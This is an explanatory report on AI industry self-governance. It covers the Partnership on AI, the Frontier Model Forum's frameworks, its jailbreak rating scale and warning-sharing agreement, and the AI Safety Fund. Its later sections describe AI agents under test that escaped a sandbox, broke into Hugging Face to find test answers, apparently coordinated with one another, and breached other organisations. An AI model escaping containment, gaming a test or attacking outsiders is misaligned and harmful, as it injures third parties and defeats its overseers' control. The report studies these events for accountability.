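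Pratt and Tanjaya, who work for the Partnership, looked at four practices: sharing information on how people use a model, supporting research on its social effects, reporting incidents, and sharing user feedback. They chose these with the help of working groups and a workshop, divided them into smaller activities, and searched for evidence that each provider carried out each activity. They rated an activity "high" if more than half of the providers did it and "low" if no more than a quarter did, or if some did it only in part.

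Of the 17 activities rated, three had no adopters, eight had low adoption and only two had high adoption. Most providers told users how to give feedback, and most disclosed money or staff for work on social effects. Because the ratings measure how many providers carry out each activity and not how well, they may make the industry look better than it is.

The two researchers found that companies made significant progress only where they had a business reason to act, such as collecting feedback they could use to train their models. They recommend that policymakers consider binding rules where companies' incentives conflict with the public interest. Although the Partnership gets about half its money from companies, this recommendation suggests that it does not exist only to argue for voluntary measures.

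Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) repeated the exercise with 13 providers. The providers, listed in Smith (2026), *Report on foundation model impacts released*, included Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek for the first time. A few leading providers had made significant progress in sharing information about usage, and the public had learned more about possible effects on jobs. The leaders had made moderate progress in sharing information about incidents and policy violations, while the rest had made only limited progress. Providers reported child sexual abuse material, but the public still could not tell how common other kinds of misuse were.

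Outside research is less encouraging. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that foundation model transparency fell in 2025 after improving the year before. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts* (2025) found that developers' own reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and that it had declined in areas such as bias and environmental impact. Its interviews suggested that developers gave such reporting low priority unless it helped them sell a product or comply with a regulation. These findings are compatible with the Partnership's, because the Partnership tracks what the leading providers do on four practices, while the other two studies look at disclosure more widely. But they make it hard to argue that the Partnership's guidance has raised standards across the industry.

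The Partnership says that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops technical standards, cited the 2025 progress report.

### AI agents and outside assurance

Since 2025 the Partnership has published several papers on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with limited supervision. One paper from that year covers detecting an agent's failures while it is still working. This matters because an agent, unlike a chatbot, may have sent a payment or deleted a file before anyone reads a log. Two more, by Talita Dias and Jacob Pratt, cover governance. Madhulika Srikumar and Eric Mibuari published *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* in October 2026, according to the Partnership's *Resource Library*.

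Srikumar, who leads the Partnership's work on AI safety governance, said in All Tech Is Human's *Responsible AI Impact Report* that her team was developing industry guidelines for monitoring agents. Such guidelines could give developers specific practices to adopt.

Another group of papers, mostly from the first half of 2026, deals with assurance, in which someone checks an AI system or its developer and vouches for the result. John Howell wrote three of them, on strengthening the field, why companies would pay for external assurance and when to trust its providers. The Partnership's own guidance lacks outside checks of this kind. The papers are recent, and the Partnership has not named a developer that has hired an assurer or changed how it monitors agents because of them.

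### The Global AI Progress Hub

On 6 July 2026, during a UN meeting on AI governance, the Partnership announced the Global AI Progress Hub, its most direct attempt to gather evidence of changed behaviour. The Partnership describes the Hub as a place where organisations document their actions, their progress and the effects of their work (Partnership on AI, 2026). It will run the Hub, organise it around its own strategic plan and open it to the public in spring 2027.

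Rebecca Finlay, the Partnership's chief executive, said the field had plenty of principles but lacked proof, which she described as "a verified, shared baseline" of good practice. The announcement describes no procedure for verifying what organisations submit. Without one, a company could report a new safety policy as progress even if its staff did not follow it, and omit any policy it had dropped.

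A separate annual report, *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*, may provide some checking by assessing whether the actions in the Hub produce results. The Partnership calls the report independent, but its members will help to pay for the project, supply much of its data and sit, alongside outsiders, on the working group that guides its method. The report's value will depend on whether the assessors can look beyond the submissions, for instance by asking for internal records or interviewing people affected by a system. The Partnership has not said that they will be able to do this.

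The Partnership names early contributors including BBC StoryWorks, which made a video series with it, and a New America project on AI for middle powers. Neither develops frontier models. The Hub will be a much better source on safety if developers publish there what they now keep private, starting with their incident reports.

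## The Frontier Model Forum: membership, governance and shared safety frameworks

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, days after making safety commitments at the White House. The Forum was smaller and more specialised than the Partnership on AI, which published its deployment guidance that October. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) lists the founders' goals, including promoting safety research, standards and independent evaluations, and working out best practices for developers.

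The Forum concentrates on severe risks to public safety, above all the possibility that a model could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or mount an advanced cyberattack. It leaves subjects such as bias in court algorithms and the pay of data workers to bodies like the Partnership.

The Frontier Model Forum's founders promised in their launch announcement to establish an Advisory Board "over the coming months", with members from varied backgrounds to help guide its strategy. They also promised a charter, an executive board and consultations with governments and civil society. In October 2023 they announced Chris Meserole as executive director, and he still leads the Forum.

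Futurism's *Extracurricular Clubhouse* called the new Forum "mostly symbolic" because no government could enforce its rules with fines or prosecutions, and noted that Meta and Elon Musk's xAI had not joined. Meta and Amazon joined on 20 May 2024, in the week of the Seoul summit. xAI is still not a member, and governments still cannot enforce the Forum's rules with fines or prosecutions.

### Who can join

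According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, an applicant must first show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. A cloud company could therefore qualify by running other developers' models for many customers.

The applicant must also have a record on safety. It must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must give evidence that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society. Its review processes must cover the whole life of a model and be capable of delaying or suspending a release, though the company need not have ever held back a model.

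Finally, members commit to taking part in the Forum's workshops and to funding its work for at least three years.

These conditions are more demanding than the Partnership's tenets, and outsiders can easily check one of them by looking for the published guidelines. But the conditions apply to applicants. The membership page describes no later review and no procedure for removing a member that abandons its guidelines or stops supporting outside evaluations.

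Testifying to a US House subcommittee in June 2026, Meserole named six members of the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum had therefore gone two years without adding a company. All six are headquartered in the United States. Besides xAI, non-members include Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China.

Capability probably does not explain all these absences, since the Forum's definition of a frontier model leaves room for developers slightly behind the leaders. Some companies may fail the safety conditions, and others may not want to pay for membership or join a group led by larger American rivals. The gaps limit what the Forum can achieve, because if all six members block a dangerous use, an attacker can still try another developer's model.

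### A board without outsiders

Every director of the Forum works for a member company. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists the board as follows.

| Director | Position |
|---|---|
| Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs, Anthropic |
| Owen Larter | Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
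| Polina Zvyagina | Director of AI Policy and Governance, Meta |
| Natasha Crampton | Chief Responsible AI Officer, Microsoft |
| Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy, OpenAI |

At least four of the Forum's six directors work in policy or public affairs. Research scientists led the Partnership on AI when it began, and its bylaws give half of the board's seats to non-profits. A director who speaks for a company on policy can probably commit it to a shared practice more readily than a researcher could. But the Forum's arrangement means that the people who would have to discipline a member are colleagues of the people who wrote that member's safety policy, or work for rivals that could be disciplined next.

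The Advisory Board was supposed to bring in other views, but there is no public sign that the Forum ever formed it. The annual report names no advisers, and the Forum's current account of its governance mentions only the executive director and a board of members' representatives. The Forum's *Publications*, which lists its news announcements back to the launch, includes the appointment of the executive director and the arrival of Amazon and Meta but nothing about an Advisory Board.

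Outsiders contribute in less formal ways. For instance, biosafety experts from outside the companies have joined the Forum's working group on biological risk, which met every two months. They can influence a paper's content but have no vote on the Forum's priorities or budget.

The Forum says it does not lobby, but it does give the US government its views. Between September 2024 and March 2026 it published five responses to federal agencies and officials, on subjects including the misuse of AI models, the national AI Action Plan and the security of AI agents. US disclosure law generally does not count answers to public requests for comment, or testimony to a congressional committee, as lobbying. The Forum's claim is therefore compatible with its activity, though not under Mark Fagan's broader definition of lobbying.

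### A small budget

The Forum reported operating revenue of $2 million in its 2024 fiscal year and $3 million in 2025. Members' fees fund the Forum, so the six companies paid an average of about $500,000 each in 2025, although the Forum does not publish individual contributions. In 2024, the Partnership on AI raised three times the Forum's 2025 revenue.

For spending, the annual report gives percentages and no dollar amounts. Programmes took 55% in one of the two years and 61% in the other, while administration took 42% and 35%. The small remainder went on what the report calls development. If the Forum spent no more than it received, its programmes cost less than $2 million a year. (The AI Safety Fund, which the Forum now manages, has separate money.)

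A budget of this size can pay for a few specialists to organise workshops and write papers, but could hardly fund a laboratory that tests every member's models. The Forum depends on its members' staff for most of its technical knowledge, which it presents as a strength because they build and attack the models every day. This dependence also leaves the Forum with little ability to find out anything its members would prefer not to share.

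### What the reports on frontier AI frameworks contain

Most of the Forum's technical work concerns frontier AI frameworks, the published policies in which developers tie dangerous capability levels to required safeguards. At the Seoul summit, the companies promised to write such policies. The Forum has worked on what the policies should contain and how a company can apply them.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how the parts of a framework work together. A developer identifies the severe risks its models might create. For each risk, it sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model needs closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards. It then tests whether the model has reached that threshold. If it has, and the system could enable serious harm without further protection, the developer adds safeguards. The framework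 also includes governance rules.

The Forum first published short briefs on these components in 2024, then four longer technical reports in 2025. The reports roughly follow the order in which a developer would need them.

| Report | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Capability Assessments* | 22 April 2025 | Testing whether a model has a dangerous capability |
| *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* | 18 June 2025 | Which risks to cover and where to set the thresholds |
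| *Frontier Mitigations* | 30 June 2025 | Safeguards |
| *Third-Party Assessments* | 4 August 2025 | Checks by outside organisations |
| *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks* | 13 February 2026 | Applying a framework to cyberattacks |

These reports describe practice, and a company cannot pass or fail them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) covers the main testing techniques that developers across the field use or are working on, without describing any single organisation's methods. This makes it easier for rivals to contribute, because none has to reveal a weakness in its own testing. Readers can learn what a good assessment might involve, but not whether Meta or OpenAI carries one out.

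The shorter briefs cover more specific problems. The Forum had published 18 of them by the end of July 2026, including six that year. One deals with tests for CBRN and cyber risks in languages other than English, and another with security practices for AI agents. A third, from February 2026, is about adversarial distillation, in which an outsider trains a model on the answers of someone else's model without permission. Members have a commercial reason to care about this, since it lets a competitor copy expensive work cheaply, and a safety reason, since the copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards.

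Judging by their titles, few of the 18 briefs are about models that act against their developers' wishes. The closest is a January 2026 brief on chain-of-thought monitorability, the extent to which people can detect a model's intentions by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. The Forum has mostly worked on people who misuse models. That fits its original purpose but covers only part of the problem that several members disclosed in 2026, when their own models reached systems they had no permission to enter.

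### One biological threshold, from test to safeguard

Members have come closest to a common threshold in biology. In May 2025 the Forum published *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief based on discussions among its members and outside biosafety experts. The annual report describes the result as an emerging industry consensus on a core threshold, the point at which a model's biological capabilities may call for further assessment, stronger safeguards or both.

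A model could lower the barriers to creating a biological threat. A beginner following a correct textbook procedure may not know what to do when it fails in the laboratory, while an experienced virologist would know what had probably gone wrong. If a model can give that kind of advice, it may enable people to do dangerous work that they could not have done before.

A developer therefore needs a test of practical knowledge. One such test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the research group SecureBio built with a grant from the AI Safety Fund. It has 322 expert-validated questions about solving problems in virus research, and the answers to many of them could help either medical researchers or an attacker. Some questions use original photographs and microscope images, so a model has to interpret what a scientist would see in the lab.

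A high score is a warning, but it does not show that the model has crossed the threshold, which concerns what a person could achieve with the model's answers. Someone given good answers may still misunderstand them, lack materials or make mistakes in the physical work. The developer therefore has to combine the score with other evidence, such as experts' judgement or trials in which people attempt related tasks with and without the model. It must also estimate how much help those people could already have found elsewhere.

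If the developer concludes that the model has reached the threshold, it must, under the logic of the frameworks, add safeguards if the model could enable serious harm without them. It might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run separate software that detects and blocks them, or restrict some functions to researchers whose identity it has checked. It would then need to test whether these safeguards work against people trying to get round them. If the evidence is ambiguous, the developer can assess the model further before it decides.

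The developer also has to decide what to reveal about the tests. In a March 2025 brief, the Forum proposes sorting this information into three tiers: public, shared only with trusted experts, and private. Some would be withheld because a detailed account of which questions a model answered well could help an attacker. This precaution is sensible, but outsiders may have to take the company's word on the most important evidence.

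The developer makes the decision at each step. The Forum does not run the test, approve the conclusion or inspect the safeguards. The safeguards are "required" by the developer's own framework, which the developer can rewrite.

### A shared scale for jailbreaks

The Forum proposed a common scale for cyber jailbreaks in November 2026 because safeguards can fail. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents version 1.0, intended for AI developers, security researchers and policymakers. Without a common scale, a company could spend its time fixing a minor problem while a more dangerous one went unfixed.

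The scale resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. Tom's Hardware reported what the lowest and highest scores mean on each of the scale's four dimensions.

| Dimension | Score of zero | Score of three |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | Abilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
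| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant direction from a skilled person | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope describe how much damage a jailbreak could do, and the other two dimensions describe how likely someone is to find and use it. A jailbreak that scores zero still needs attention, but a company can handle it through its usual security procedures.

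Anthropic had published a similar draft four months earlier. Mitchell (2026) reported on it in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* on 3 July, as the company made its Fable 5 model available again worldwide. Anthropic's draft has four closely matching dimensions and also adds up the scores. Tom's Hardware called the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that one was developed from the other. Anthropic's head of public affairs thanked security experts across the member companies for the Forum's version, so several firms contributed to it.

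The two scales differ in some details. Anthropic's capability score goes up to four, and its final ratings run from zero to four, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Raters can raise the final level above the calculated one, for example when a company cannot fix the problem quickly, but they cannot lower it. These differences are small enough for the two scales to merge, and Anthropic said it wanted its draft to become an agreed standard.

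Both scales measure capability gain against the tools that exist at the time of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in very widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have earned a serious rating. The same jailbreak with the same result would score zero today, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

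This is a reasonable way for a security team with limited time to set priorities, but it is less suitable for judging how dangerous AI models have become overall. If one developer releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of other companies' models will be rated less serious, because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. A falling average rating could then mean either that safeguards have improved or that dangerous capabilities have spread.

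It is too early to say whether the scale works. The Forum plans to test whether different people give the same jailbreak similar ratings and whether higher ratings correspond to greater risk. It advises against relying on the scale until it is finished. The Forum's announcement includes statements of support from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not from Meta, perhaps only because the company did not supply one. The announcement does not commit any member to fix a critical jailbreak within a set time or to tell the public about it.

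### Where members' frameworks still differ

By February 2026 all six members had published a framework that identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The same model could still trigger different safeguards at different companies, because the members have yet to agree on several of the choices that determine which safeguards apply.

The most important choice is the baseline, the situation against which a developer measures the help its model gives. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this an open question that might benefit from a common approach across the industry. For example, one company might compare its model with what a person could do using a search engine, while another with an equally capable model compares it with the AI systems that anyone can already use. The second company could find a much smaller difference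 and decide that its model is below the threshold.

If the baseline moves with the market, each new model may help a novice only slightly more than the models already on sale, so none ever crosses the threshold even though the total increase over several years is large. With a fixed baseline, small increases eventually add up and a model crosses the threshold. However, a company may then have to spend heavily to block help that people can easily get from a competitor, with little safety benefit. Both choices are defensible, so the members' frameworks could continue to differ even if every company acted in good faith.

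Testing methods also vary. In 2025 the Forum said its members were still working on standardised ways of assessing capabilities and better models of how an attack would unfold. Two companies can therefore adopt the same written threshold and reach different conclusions about the same model because one ran harder tests. Members were also still looking for ways to show by experiment that a safeguard works. Without such a method, one company may judge a safeguard sufficient on evidence that another would reject.

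Better measurement cannot settle how much risk is acceptable in return for a model's benefits. A model that helps thousands of medical researchers may also slightly help a few dangerous people, and someone has to decide whether to release it. The Forum says this decision requires public discussion and input from a wide range of people. For now each member decides for itself, and the Advisory Board that might have brought some of those people into the Forum has not appeared.

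## The Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share warnings

The Forum runs a private channel through which members can warn one another when safeguards fail, though it does not check those safeguards itself. On 28 March 2025, it announced that all six members had signed an agreement to use the channel. The agreement is voluntary, so companies may share warnings but are not obliged to.

According to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. It also tested the idea on material that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had tracked, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. Under the agreement, companies can also exchange information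 they would not want to publish, such as a jailbreak that still works.

### What members can share, and who sees it

The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone defeat a model's protections. These include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Threats are attempts to access or manipulate a model without permission, and a member might report who is attacking and how. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon, hacking, or acting without human direction.

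The definitions of vulnerabilities and threats mostly assume that an outsider is attacking a model. An attack on an outsider by a developer's own model fits best under capabilities of concern, which include hacking and autonomy. The agreement therefore lets members warn one another about such an attack, although it seems to be aimed mainly at other dangers.

The Forum has published only an outline of how members share warnings. When a company decides that a finding fits one of the categories, it sends the finding through the Forum's secure system. The other members' technical teams can then use it for nine purposes listed in a May 2026 Forum brief. They may, for example, improve their filters, design tests, look for the same weakness in their own systems or train a model to close a known safety gap. All nine purposes concern safety or security, so a company could not properly use a rival's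 warning to plan a product.

The Forum has not explained whether every member receives every warning, how quickly a company should send one, or whether recipients must act on it. It also has not described a penalty for misusing a rival's information. A member could apparently receive warnings without ever sending any.

Only members take part, which excludes governments, academics and all other developers. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a collection of working jailbreaks would be very useful to an attacker, and companies would share less if a warning exposed their trade secrets or put them at risk under competition law.

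In February 2026 the Forum reported on the agreement's first year in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, improved safety protocols and details of security vulnerabilities. The Forum had also used the shared material to write guidance on dual-use prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker, and to build datasets for testing how models answer them. It planned to try sharing information with developers outside the Forum.

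Outsiders cannot check this account. The Forum did not say how many warnings members shared, and it named no case in which one company's warning led another to fix something. Its claim that sharing made members' models safer is plausible, but the same report could describe hundreds of urgent warnings or a handful of routine ones.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* (2026), the brief that also lists the nine permitted uses, distinguishes the three terms in its title, which people often use interchangeably. A hypothetical attack on a water company shows the difference.

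As an example of information sharing, suppose a tester at one developer finds a prompt that gets its model to write working code for taking over the pumps at a water plant. The developer sends the prompt to the other members before anyone has used it to cause harm. Two of them find that it works on their models too, and they block it. The next warning may come from one of the companies that received this one.

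Before the developer has finished its own fix, a criminal discovers the same prompt and shuts down a real plant. The developer's security team suspends the criminal's accounts and tightens the filters, and it may hire forensic specialists or help the plant's engineers work out which machines the code reached. The team has to do this within hours, so rehearsing beforehand helps a great deal.

The developer may also have to report the attack to a public authority, depending on the law, which defines what counts as an incident and sets a deadline. These reports go only from the company to the authority, and they let officials see what is going wrong across the industry. Once the emergency is over, the developer can share what it learned through the Forum, which may help other members prevent the next attack.

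The Forum wants legal reporting duties to cover a narrow, well-defined set of incidents, and considers voluntary channels generally better for near misses and early warning signs. It argues that broad duties would overwhelm officials with trivial reports, and that companies would stop confiding in one another if doing so could trigger a legal duty to report. It also wants reporting deadlines that leave time to investigate.

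These are reasonable concerns, but the arrangement would also suit the members. If the tester's discovery counts as a near miss, the water company and the government might not hear about it until the pumps stop. The Forum's approach depends on companies recognising important early signs and choosing to share them, and outsiders can't see whether they do.

The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, made a similar case to Congress on 4 June 2026. In his written testimony (Meserole, 2026), he called the arrangement a voluntary "side agreement" and advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels rather than build new ones. He also asked for guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the public could obtain information that a company had volunteered to an agency.

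### Warnings about copied models

The best-documented use of the channel concerns adversarial distillation, the unauthorised copying of a model through its answers. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In February 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each published a warning about outsiders distilling models without permission. On 6 April Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to help one another detect such copying.

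The report relied mostly on unnamed sources, but OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to a longer version of the story, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI had already told Congress that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work.

Pooling information makes sense here because copying is hard to recognise. Someone might ask a model to explain its reasoning, or to grade another model's answers, to collect training data. But students and researchers ask for the same things, as the Frontier Model Forum admits in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). A company on its own may see only a few odd accounts where several companies together would see a campaign. Pooling also makes mistakes more harmful, since a researcher whom one company wrongly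 suspects could lose access to several models at once.

Hacking is the clearest example of the safety argument. A model that learns to write code from another model's answers may become good at hacking while learning little about when to refuse. Meserole told Congress that hackers linked to a foreign state could use the copied abilities against the United States, and that if the copier releases its model openly, anyone can misuse it without safeguards to stop them.

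US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation also costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in profit, according to an unnamed person quoted by Bloomberg. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* described the cooperation mainly as a defence against cheaper Chinese competitors, whose models have been tried by companies such as Pinterest and Airbnb.

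One way to separate the motives is to look at which copying the industry objects to. The Forum counts distillation as authorised if a company does it in-house or has a permissive licence. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee that people largely regard researchers' use of distillation as legitimate as long as they are not building a commercial competitor. Both tests protect the owner's business. A test based on safety would rule out any copy without adequate safeguards, even a licensed one, and might allow an unlicensed copy with good ones.

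The safety concern may still be real. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from IAPS, a think tank that sells no AI models, treats the copying as a security problem and argues that some of the copied abilities could have military uses. It calls the industry's defences necessary but insufficient. Blocking a large copying campaign probably both improves security and protects revenue, so limiting the agreement to safety and security purposes does little to keep commercial motives out.

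The commercial motive matters for judging the channel. A company loses almost nothing by warning a rival about a firm that copies models, and the warning hurts a competitor of both. It is much harder for a company to admit to a rival that one of its own models has escaped from a test, and the events of 2026 gave several members a reason to do so.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off some of their usual safeguards and put them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet. The models got out through flaws in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

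Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal OpenAI team had noticed by 26 May that models under test were reaching the internet. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI let the evaluation continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI investigated and locked down the software but did not yet understand the scale of what was happening.

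Anthropic had a similar problem. Its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests that dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta has also reported a breach. The table combines Anadolu's dates with those OpenAI gave in its technical report and at a security conference.

| Event in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned |
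|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet from a sandbox | By 26 May | Late May | August |
| The agents cause an outage inside OpenAI | Early July | Early July | August |
| The agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its models | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |

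OpenAI announced its role quickly, the day after it made the connection. But more than six weeks passed between the late-May discovery and the attack, and the public did not learn that a team had noticed until OpenAI published its full report on 26 August. In the report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The late-May discovery is a clear example of the early signs the Forum wants companies to share voluntarily. The Forum had published its brief on the subject two weeks before. On 3 June it published another brief, on security for AI agents, and Meserole summarised it for Congress the next day. This brief recommends firm technical limits on an agent's environment, because the model itself can fail unpredictably. By then OpenAI's agents had already got past such limits, and a warning would have given the other members a reason to test their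 own sandboxes.

It is unclear how much a warning would have achieved. Anthropic's tests went wrong partly because of how people had set them up, and some had happened before OpenAI noticed anything. OpenAI also failed to see how serious its discovery was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. A company cannot share a warning it has not recognised, so the main failure was probably inside OpenAI.

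### What the Forum did about them

There is no public evidence that the Forum's channel played any part in these cases. In its disclosure of 21 July and the updates that followed, OpenAI (2026) described contacting both Hugging Face and the maker of Artifactory, as well as the owners of other services whose accounts its models had used. It also named the security company CrowdStrike and two research groups as advisers or investigators, but did not mention the Forum. The publications listed on the Forum's website on 10 September included nothing about the break-ins at Hugging Face or at the three organisations.

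This silence is hard to interpret. OpenAI may have warned the other members privately in June or July, and the Forum's rules would have kept that confidential. Or it may have told them nothing before its public announcement. ITPro reported that the announcement prompted the similar admissions from Anthropic and Meta. If so, the announcement alerted the two companies, as the channel was supposed to do, though neither is known to have said whether it also received a private warning.

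Hugging Face and the company that makes Artifactory most needed the information, but neither belongs to the Forum, so both were outside the channel. When Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with Forum members' frontier models, the models' safety filters blocked some of the work, The Record reported, so the team used an open model on its own computers. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions for defensive work. It could have arranged that access before the attack if the channel had included likely victims.

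Others in the industry publicly asked for information. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details from OpenAI. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wanted OpenAI to release the details for the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI staff described the agents' behaviour at a security conference in early August, Eastland reported in *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face*.

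The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, working with a contractor from Redwood Research. It was published on the same day as OpenAI's report, and anyone can read and criticise it, unlike the Forum's exchanges. But the investigators reviewed only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of late May and June, when a warning to other developers would have been most useful.

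Reporting laws may not fill the gap either. Constantin points out that Europe's rules may not cover the model that OpenAI mainly blames, which the company built for internal research and never released. Australia's planned law would require developers to report incidents quickly, but it might not cover a near miss inside a laboratory.

The Forum could make its channel easier to judge, without revealing any attacks, by publishing how many warnings members sent each year, how long they took to send them and how many concerned the sender's own models. If that last count were zero for 2026, it would mean that members had used the channel that year only to warn one another about outsiders.

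## The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's members share warnings only with each other, but they have also used the AI Safety Fund to pay outsiders to look for dangers in their models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the fund with four philanthropic donors on 25 October 2023. It started with just over $10 million and had awarded 23 grants by the end of 2025.

The four companies had promised at the White House that July to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems. In OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), they described the fund as an important part of keeping that promise. The fund would mainly support new tests for dangerous capabilities and new methods of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

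### Who paid

The philanthropic donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The announcement gave a total but no individual amounts, and it counted the Packard Foundation as a donor although the foundation had not yet formally committed any money.

Two of the contributions have since become public. Cause IQ's *Meridian Prime*, an entry in a database of non-profits, lists $1 million from a fund run by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, earmarked for the AI Safety Fund. OpenAI's non-profit arm gave the AI Safety Fund $1 million in 2024, its largest grant that year, according to AllMind's *OpenAI Nonprofit Gave $7.5 Million in 2024 Before Restructuring*. If that was OpenAI's whole share and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft each gave about the same, philanthropists supplied more than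 half of the money, but those three companies may have given much more.

At the launch, the companies said they expected more partners to contribute. The Frontier Model Forum now calls the fund a $12 million initiative but names the same donors as in 2023, with Schmidt's organisation, Schmidt Sciences, in place of Schmidt. Amazon and Meta, which joined the Forum in 2024, are not on the list.

### How the fund chose projects

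The companies had promised a call for proposals within a few months. Instead, the fund gave its first grants to researchers it had approached itself, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (April 2024).

The AI Safety Fund issued open calls more than a year after the launch. In November 2024 its *RFP* (2024), or request for proposals, offered $350,000 to $600,000 for biosecurity projects lasting up to a year. The fund offered the same terms for cybersecurity projects. In December it added a call with a limit of $500,000 for work on AI agents and on ways to authenticate synthetic media. Universities, non-profits, independent researchers and companies with a social mission could all apply.

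The calls suggested specific questions, such as whether a model contains information on how to obtain a virus that could cause a pandemic, including where laboratories store such viruses and how someone might get round the controls. A team that wanted to test this had until 20 January 2025 to submit a timeline with milestones, a plan for getting feedback from other scientists, and a procedure for handling sensitive discoveries. Evaluators would also consider the team's record, the work's likely practical benefit and its effect on diversity in research. The fund preferred grantees to release their work under an open-source licence, but accepted limits on access if publication could cause harm.

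An advisory committee of outside experts, experts from AI companies and experienced grantmakers was to help select proposals. The calls do not name the evaluators or say whether company employees would score proposals. Applicants had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy, but the calls do not say how the fund would handle an adviser whose employer makes the model being tested. They state that the fund is independent of its funders and that criticizing them would not rule out a proposal.

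Grantees also had to work on models that developers had already deployed. None of the three calls offered access to unreleased models or to versions without safeguards, though a grantee could have arranged access privately with a company. These rules would have excluded a study of the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face attack.

### The Forum takes over

At first, the Meridian Institute, a non-profit that helps organisations work together, ran the fund through its affiliate Meridian Prime. The Forum says that in June 2025 Meridian announced it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. According to a notice on a copy of the fund's website, the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" would help match research spending to emerging safety priorities.

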